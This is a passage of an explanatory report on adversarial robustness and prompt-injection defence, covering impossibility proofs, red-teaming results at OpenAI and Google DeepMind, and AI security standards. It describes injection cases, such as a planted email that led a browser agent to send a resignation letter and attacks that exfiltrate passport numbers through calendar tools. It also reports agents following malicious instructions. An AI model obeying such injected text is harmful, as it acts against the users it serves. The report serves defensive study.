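| Possible changes | Anything that keeps the program working | Signs, stickers and objects by the road, but not individual pixels | Any text, and possibly pictures, in a message |
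| Attempts | Many, if the attacker can test files privately | Many in rehearsal, few on a particular road | Many, because emails cost almost nothing |

A perturbation budget makes little sense for a malware detector, because attackers can rewrite almost the whole file as long as the program still works. Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks designed for images often produce impossible examples when applied to security data. A defence should therefore rely on properties that are hard to change, such as what the program does when it runs. The developer should also retrain the detector often and combine it with checks that don't use machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues add that an imperfect detector can still catch unsophisticated attackers or send suspicious files to the right expert. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if the simulated attacks produce working programs rather than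 just change a few numbers.

An attacker who can alter individual pixels between a car's camera and the neural network has already broken into the car's computer, and probably has easier ways to cause a crash. Someone at the roadside can only change what the camera sees. This favours defences that check the camera against maps and other sensors, and that keep the car driving safely when a sign is missing or unreadable. Training should include stickers, partly covered signs and bad weather as well as faint noise.

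An attacker can send an email agent any text they like, and the user may never read it. Even a low success rate is dangerous because the attacker can email many users. If an injection fools the agent once in 1,000 messages, sending it to 100,000 users will succeed about 100 times. The main defence should therefore limit what the agent can do after reading a stranger's message, as CaMeL does. Training the agent against injections and filtering messages also help, because they reduce how often the agent reaches those limits.

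If the agent also processes images, it needs protection against the Zurich team's attack. An altered photograph of a damaged parcel might cause it to report that the parcel arrived intact. Restricting the agent's tools would stop it from sending data to the attacker, but wouldn't correct that report. For decisions that matter, the agent should show the user the original image alongside its description.

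## Whether any fixed defence can be complete

Attackers can change their methods after a defender has chosen a threat model and built a defence for it. Some security researchers conclude that no fixed defence will last, so defenders have to keep searching for new attacks and updating their systems. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues for this view mathematically, using Gödel's incompleteness theorem. NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, publicised the paper in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

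### Vassilev's argument

Vassilev defines a policy as an organisation's decision about which prompts are unacceptable, and a guardrail as anything that enforces it, such as a filter or a trained refusal. He models every guardrail as a "checker", which takes a statement (such as "the policy forbids prompt x") and a proposed proof, and outputs 1 only if the proof is valid.

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. The argument goes like this:

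1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that "every program that prints x is longer than n bits".
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement, and then prints that x.
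4. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes few bits to write. One million takes 20. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A short program would then print x, although the checker had confirmed that no short program can. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. He gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once.

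### Where the proof falls short

The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and the proof doesn't connect this to a guardrail's task of deciding whether a prompt is forbidden. A filter can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing the shortest program that prints it. Step 3 also assumes that a program can go through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length, and a guardrail that could do this could block them all.

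The conclusion also has simple counterexamples. A shop's chatbot might accept only 100 questions, all of which its developer has tested. This guardrail is finite and never changes, yet no adversarial prompt gets past it. A valid theorem would have to require the guardrail to let through a wide range of harmless prompts, which Vassilev's does not.

A further problem with the version for real models is that, if the number of possible prompts is finite, an enormous table could in principle list the right decision for each one. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to check every prompt, but that limit comes from computing power, not from Gödel's theorem.

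Other researchers have found limits that do apply to guardrails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) sets out that a guard can be exact if and only if some program can always decide whether the policy has been followed. A program can always check whether a particular password has been printed, but not whether another program will delete files, because that program might do a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another will end. A guard can still be safe if it blocks every program it can't verify, but it will then block many harmless ones.

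Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, require the filter to accept harmless prompts. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, while a much faster filter can't detect that the prompt contains a puzzle. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography.

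This shows that prompt filters can't protect every possible model, but Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's activations. A filter on the output might still catch the harmful answer. Ball and colleagues prove that output filtering can also fail, but only where it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful, as it might be for a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

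### Geometric limits on classifiers

Researchers asked the same question about image classifiers some years earlier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, base their answer on a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a globe with a radius of 1, the southern hemisphere and all points within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 picture, they make up all but about one seven-millionth. The share left out is at most

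√(π/8) · exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

where n is the number of dimensions and ε the distance.

Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points near it. If a classifier labels at most half of the sphere "dog", then almost every point is within 0.1 of one it labels as something else. If pictures of dogs were spread evenly over the sphere, the classifier would misclassify nearly all of them, either immediately or after a small change. This holds however the classifier was built.

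Real pictures aren't spread evenly, and this greatly weakens the result. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for pictures with colour values between 0 and 1. With an L2 budget of 0.5, which is common for CIFAR-10, the share of a class that is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

1 − 0.066 · U

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with an even spread over all possible pictures. If U is above about 15, the formula guarantees nothing. A class whose pictures avoided half the range of just four colour values would already have a U of at least 16. Almost all combinations of colour values look like static, so the density of a real class must be vastly higher.

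Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. But they found that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of pixels. When they enlarged handwritten digits to about as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, adversarially trained networks were still much more robust on the digits than on CIFAR-10.

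Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much robustness concentration rules out on real photographs. The pictures a classifier gets wrong form a region, and an attacker can push any nearby picture into it with a small change. They searched for regions with as few CIFAR-10 pictures nearby as possible. One contained 5.9% of the test pictures, and only 18.1% were inside it or within 8/255 of it. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier with about 94% clean and 82% robust accuracy.

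For a classifier that makes about as many ordinary mistakes as the network of Mądry and colleagues, the estimated limit on robust accuracy was 71%. The network itself had 47%, about 24 percentage points lower. The best network in Bunzel's comparison now has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, which is about 7 points below the estimated limit for its clean accuracy. Both estimates could be too low, because a better search might find a region with fewer pictures nearby. The search also didn't produce a working classifier, and training one that reaches the estimated limit might be much harder than finding such a region.

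### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

A robust classifier might exist but take too much computation to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that this can happen for a broad class of learning algorithms, even when there is enough training data. In a follow-up, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built such a problem from cryptography:

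1. Each example is a string of bits, and the first bit gives its class.
2. In class 0, the other bits come from a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key. In class 1, they are truly random.
3. An ordinary classifier just reads the first bit and is always right.
4. An attacker sets the first bit to 0 in every example. The classifier now has to tell the generator's output from random bits. This is easy with the key, but no practical amount of training can replace it.

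Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed that the key was known to help only if the attacker changed very few bits. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, they used error-correcting codes to build a similar problem in which a robust classifier exists even if the attacker changes an eighth of the bits.

But Degwekar and colleagues also give a reason for optimism. They proved that any problem with an efficient robust classifier that is too hard to learn could serve as a basis for cryptography. It would be very surprising if classifying photographs of cats and dogs could serve that purpose, so they suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural problem, an efficient way to learn it probably does too. Their proof uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", so a robust classifier for photographs might still be hard to learn in a weaker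 sense.

Human vision is the best evidence that a robust classifier for photographs exists. People make few mistakes and mostly don't notice the changes that fool networks. Bubeck and colleagues count this as evidence that robust classification is possible. However, nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so human vision has never faced attacks as strong as those used on networks. Some of the adversarial images in Bartoldson and colleagues' tests also fooled people. People are a less encouraging example for language, since many fall for scams.

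### Existence, effort and harm

Even a correct proof that some attack exists wouldn't show that anyone can find it easily or that it does serious harm. Successful attacks almost certainly exist for general-purpose language models, since people found them for all 13 models in Gray Swan's contest.

The effort needed to find an attack varies widely. Google DeepMind's automated attacks needed less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, while one universal jailbreak of Anthropic's newer guard took 100 hours. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for finding attacks. He told NIST that he aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. How much harm an attack does depends mostly on the rest of the system. For example, an injection can't make an agent forward someone's tax documents if the agent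 can't send anything.

Proofs about limited properties don't conflict with any of these results, because they don't cover every possible attack. Gödel's theorem shows that some true statements have no proof, but a great many others can still be proved. A certificate proves one narrow statement, for example that no change of up to 2/255 alters a particular network's answer on a particular picture. CaMeL can guarantee that a file goes only to people on a list unless the user approves someone else, because comparing an address with a list is a simple calculation.

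### How developers find and repair weaknesses

Even without Vassilev's theorem, there is a case for constantly updating defences, because outsiders have broken most published defences and developers can't list every possible attack in advance. Vassilev recommends that organisations search for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

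OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. As with GPT-Red, a trained attacker revises its injections after seeing how the agent responds. In this case, it tests them in a simulator that returns the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When the attacker finds a new type of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it, improves the monitoring and other safeguards around the agent, releases the updated version and continues the search.

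In one case, OpenAI's attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's hidden reasoning. Even so, OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

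OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI later reported that the success rate of one of GPT-Red's attacks fell from over 95% to under 10%, but it had trained the newer model on GPT-Red's attacks, so the fall mainly shows that OpenAI repaired a known weakness.

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured both old and new attacks in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with safe replies, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. When they replayed 1,799 prompts with injections designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

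They then let three automated attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5. Each tried to make the model send a user's passport number to the attacker through an email or a calendar entry. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens.

| Route and attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
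| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar tool. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Attacks also didn't consistently take more queries to find. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0.

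A warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate through the calendar to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning. Shi and colleagues caution that such a warning may work less well against more complex attacks, and that users sometimes want the model to share private information. They also trained and tested the model with the same three attack methods, so they can't tell how well it resists others.

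Automated attacks miss weaknesses that people find, so developers also pay outsiders to report them. Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, uncovered a universal jailbreak of the company's first guards. Logs help developers notice attacks already under way, and closing the accounts involved makes further attempts harder. Fast repairs also limit the harm. If an attack harms 50 users an hour, a repair after six hours rather than three days means 300 victims instead of 3,600.

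An update can also undo earlier progress, as when jailbreak resistance got worse in GPT-6.2. Developers therefore have a reason to replay old attacks on every new version.

This way of working requires the developer to control the system. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't read their logs, close their accounts or force them to install an update. The developer's defence is then limited to the resistance the model had when it was released.

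## What standards, laws and developers have settled on

Standards bodies, legislators and AI companies have had to choose among defences while researchers were still arguing about them. Comparing their documents is one way to measure agreement, but only some of the documents are legally binding. Advice from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary, whereas a company that breaks the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

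### Three defences for classifiers

NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 contains the nearest thing to an official shortlist of defences. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers broke many published defences for classifiers, and name three classes that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. They do not list purification as a separate defence, and they consider detecting adversarial examples about as hard as resisting them.

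The taxonomy presents these three defenses as candidates. Vassilev and colleagues warn that all three trade accuracy against robustness and need extra computation, and they call designing models that are both robust and accurate an open problem. A hospital protecting a classifier of medical scans wouldn't learn from the taxonomy which defense to use, what perturbation budget to assume, or how much robust accuracy is enough. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately give no advice on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

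It describes designing a defence as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process", because for many tasks nobody has an algorithm with proven security. The field also lacks reliable benchmarks, so readers can't compare results across papers. RobustBench has largely fixed this for image classifiers that face small pixel changes, but most systems that companies want to protect are not of this kind.

Vassilev and colleagues also note that engineers in aviation and cryptography, where formal verification has a long history, now use it mainly where regulations require it, because it is so expensive. If neural networks follow the same pattern, faster verification programs may not bring proofs into common use unless regulators also require them, which the AI Act does not do.

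Germany's information-security agency, the BSI, published best-practice guidelines for defending deep networks in 2022, before the taxonomy appeared and before chatbots were in wide use. The international bodies ISO and IEC have concentrated on measuring robustness instead. Their ISO/IEC 24029 series began in 2021 with an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. A second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, in which the tester states a property, for example that the network's answer stays the same for every input in a certain region, and then tries to prove it. The tester also chooses the region, so one company could follow the standard with a budget of 1/255 and another with 8/255.

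### A longer list for language models

Vassilev and colleagues name no resilient classes of defence for language models. They give a long list of measures instead, most of them with a caveat:

- Developers can train the model to rank instructions by how far it should trust their source.
- Separate models can screen prompts and replies, but attackers can fool these too, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.
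- Software can rephrase a prompt before the model reads it, which may make the answers worse.
- The system can run several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the answers, an idea borrowed from randomized smoothing. Every copy needs another run of the model.
- The provider can limit the number of queries and hide the model's probabilities, which makes automated searches harder but also gets in the way of some legitimate users.
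- The provider can log activity, ban malicious users and repair weaknesses.
- Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a jailbroken model has less to reveal. The model may then also be worse at recognising harmful content.

There is much less agreement on this list than on the one for classifiers, but more on what to do when these measures fail. Vassilev and colleagues, like David C, suggest designing applications on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

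OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, takes a similar position. It ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications and doubts that any foolproof prevention exists. It recommends filtering inputs and outputs, marking text from outside sources, giving the application as few privileges as possible, having a person approve high-risk actions, and regularly simulating attacks. It doesn't include retraining the model among its measures against injection, which makes sense because most of its readers build on a model that another company trained.

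MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI, also lists countermeasures, but it is a poor guide to which of them work. It has named both adversarial training and network distillation as ways to harden a model. Distillation trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, and Carlini and Wagner defeated this defence in 2016.

Vassilev and colleagues warn that models that take both pictures and text aren't automatically more robust, even when the two carry the same information, because an attacker can mislead the model through one of them or attack both at once. They also warn about compressing a model, which developers often do by storing its parameters with fewer bits so that it can run on a phone. The compressed model keeps the original's weaknesses and can gain new ones, so a good test score for the full model may not apply to the version people use.

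### The move towards agents

The 2025 taxonomy has only two paragraphs on the security of agents and describes research on the subject as still at an early stage. NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026 and describes it as focused on attacks on agents and the defences against them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the text may change.

The draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents. The 2025 edition already gave each type of attack a number, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. With a common index, a buyer can ask a supplier whether it has tested for a particular attack, and both will mean the same thing. It doesn't tell them what result to expect from the test. (The draft refers to "SI systems" because NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in several of its projects.)

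NIST is also writing "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls already used by US federal agencies, to AI. The overlays draw on the 2025 taxonomy but are closer to a checklist. The planned set covers generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a full draft was due in the summer and one for agents by early autumn, with final versions by 2027.

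The overlays may have more practical effect than the taxonomy, because security staff already work with the catalogue that the overlays modify. An agency could apply its existing access rules to an email agent, as it does to an employee. Access rules are easier to put in a checklist than robustness, because an agency can confirm that an agent has no permission to send money, but cannot confirm that no text will ever mislead it.

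### Advice for security managers

A third NIST project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is for the people who run an organisation's security. The profile arranges its advice under the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists securing AI systems against adversarial inputs among a security team's tasks, along with training employees and keeping data accurate. The National Law Review concludes from the profile that a company's risk assessments should cover adversarial inputs, model evasion and data poisoning.

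The Profile is voluntary and deliberately neutral about technology, so it leaves the choice of defence to the reader. This keeps the advice from going out of date as quickly as the defences do. But according to NIST, people at a January 2026 workshop on the draft wanted specific risk-based guidance and consistent terms for AI, among other things. The draft uses "adversarial training", for example, to mean exercises that prepare security staff for attacks, while the taxonomy uses it to mean training a network on adversarial examples.

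Comments on the draft closed on 30 January. In June, NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual among laws in naming adversarial examples. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintain it throughout their working life, and resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err.

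The article requires makers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use and the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum robust accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. A company that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which gives companies a strong reason to follow it.

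In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Two of the drafts relate to Article 15: prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. The organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for delaying the high-risk rules. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the start of those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

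Article 15 also doesn't directly cover many of the systems that researchers worry about. A malware detector or an ordinary email agent usually isn't high-risk under the Act. A car's camera system can be, but the Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The Act may still cover the email agent indirectly, through the model it runs on, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds that these developers' safeguards must be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, but it sets no numerical threshold.

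ETSI, another European standards organisation, was quicker. It published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 and turned them into a full European standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026. Companies that adopt the standard must design their systems to withstand adversarial attacks, give those systems only the permissions they need, test them before release and log what they do. The standard is more concrete than Article 15 on permissions and testing, but not on robustness, because a company could meet the requirement to withstand attacks with almost any defence it can justify.

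### What developers deploy and who checks it

The largest developers use similar combinations of defences for their agents. OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, adds monitoring, and has its browser agent ask the user before taking consequential actions. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it trains Claude on prompt injections and scans untrusted text with classifiers. Google said in June 2025 that it trains Gemini on attacks, uses classifiers to detect injections, removes suspicious links with software, and requires confirmation of risky actions. None of them has published a robustness certificate for its language models. Developers describe their own defences favourably, and their scores come from different tests.

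Outside assessment is therefore valuable, and the US government does some of it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By January, CAISI had completed 14 pre-release tests of models, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026): eight of OpenAI's, five of Anthropic's and one of xAI's. The companies took part voluntarily. The tests dealt with national security, so they weren't general audits of resistance to attack.

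CAISI also found security flaws in the products of three leading US companies and built complete attacks to learn how hard the flaws were to exploit. The companies fixed all the flaws. One attack could take over ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that this attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and worked about half the time, and that it fixed the problem within one business day. Testing the model alone would have missed the software flaws, which is a good reason to let outsiders attack the finished product.

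Outside tests can also compare developers on equal terms. In September 2025, NIST's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack and jailbreak than leading US models, including ones that anyone can download. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on US models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI isn't neutral, since its instructions include ensuring the dominance of US standards, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

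### What ordinary companies do

Most companies that use AI didn't train the model and can't retrain it. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

Later surveys ask a more modest question, whether organisations have a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, which Cisco quotes, only 37% did, though 66% expected AI to affect cybersecurity more than anything else in the coming year. In the next year's edition, the 37% had risen to 64%.

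That is a fast improvement, if the answers are accurate. But a "process" might be a form the supplier fills in, and the question doesn't mention adversarial attacks. A company could truthfully answer yes without having tested its own chatbot with a prompt injection. Lack of time and expertise probably explains some of this. At NIST's workshops and working sessions, security managers said current operations already kept them fully occupied, and few people had training in both AI and security.

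### The practices side by side

In the table, "required" under ETSI means required of anyone who claims to follow the standard. The AI Act column describes the duties for high-risk systems unless otherwise noted.

| Practice | NIST taxonomy (2025) | EU AI Act | ETSI baseline | OWASP on prompt injection | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model on attacks | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Absent | Used by all three |
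| Prove robustness within a budget | Recommended for classifiers | Absent | Absent | Absent | None published for language models |
| Screen inputs or outputs | Recommended for language models | Detecting attacks required where appropriate | Input checks required | Recommended | Used by all three |
| Limit the system's permissions | Recommended | Absent | Required | Recommended | Used in some products |
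| Keep a person in control | Absent | Human oversight required | Human oversight recommended | Approval recommended for high-risk actions | Used for some actions |
| Attack the system before release | Recommended | Required for the most powerful general-purpose models | Security testing required | Recommended | Used by all three |
| Monitor the system after release | Recommended | Required | Required | Recommended under a separate risk | Used by all three |
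| Reach a numerical pass mark for robustness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | No shared mark |

Testing before release and monitoring afterwards have the widest support, and both fit the continuous updating that NIST has promoted since June. Neither depends on a particular theory of how to make a network robust. NIST and the large developers support training on attacks, but it is missing from the documents written mainly for companies that use other people's models. Two of the three classes of defense that NIST considers resilient, randomized smoothing and formal verification, provide proofs of robustness, but none of the other documents in the table recommends or requires such proofs.

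The last row matters most to anyone who has to check compliance. OpenAI reports that attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 0.21% of attempts in its own test but in 8.5% of scenarios in Gray Swan's, which allowed repeated attempts. With no required number, a supplier could cite either figure as proof of an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the documents in the table don't specify which one the buyer should ask for.

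A usable pass mark would have to specify the attack, the number of attempts, what counts as a success, and the highest acceptable success rate. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and would have to repeat the test after each major update. The result would apply only to the kind of attack the auditor had tried.
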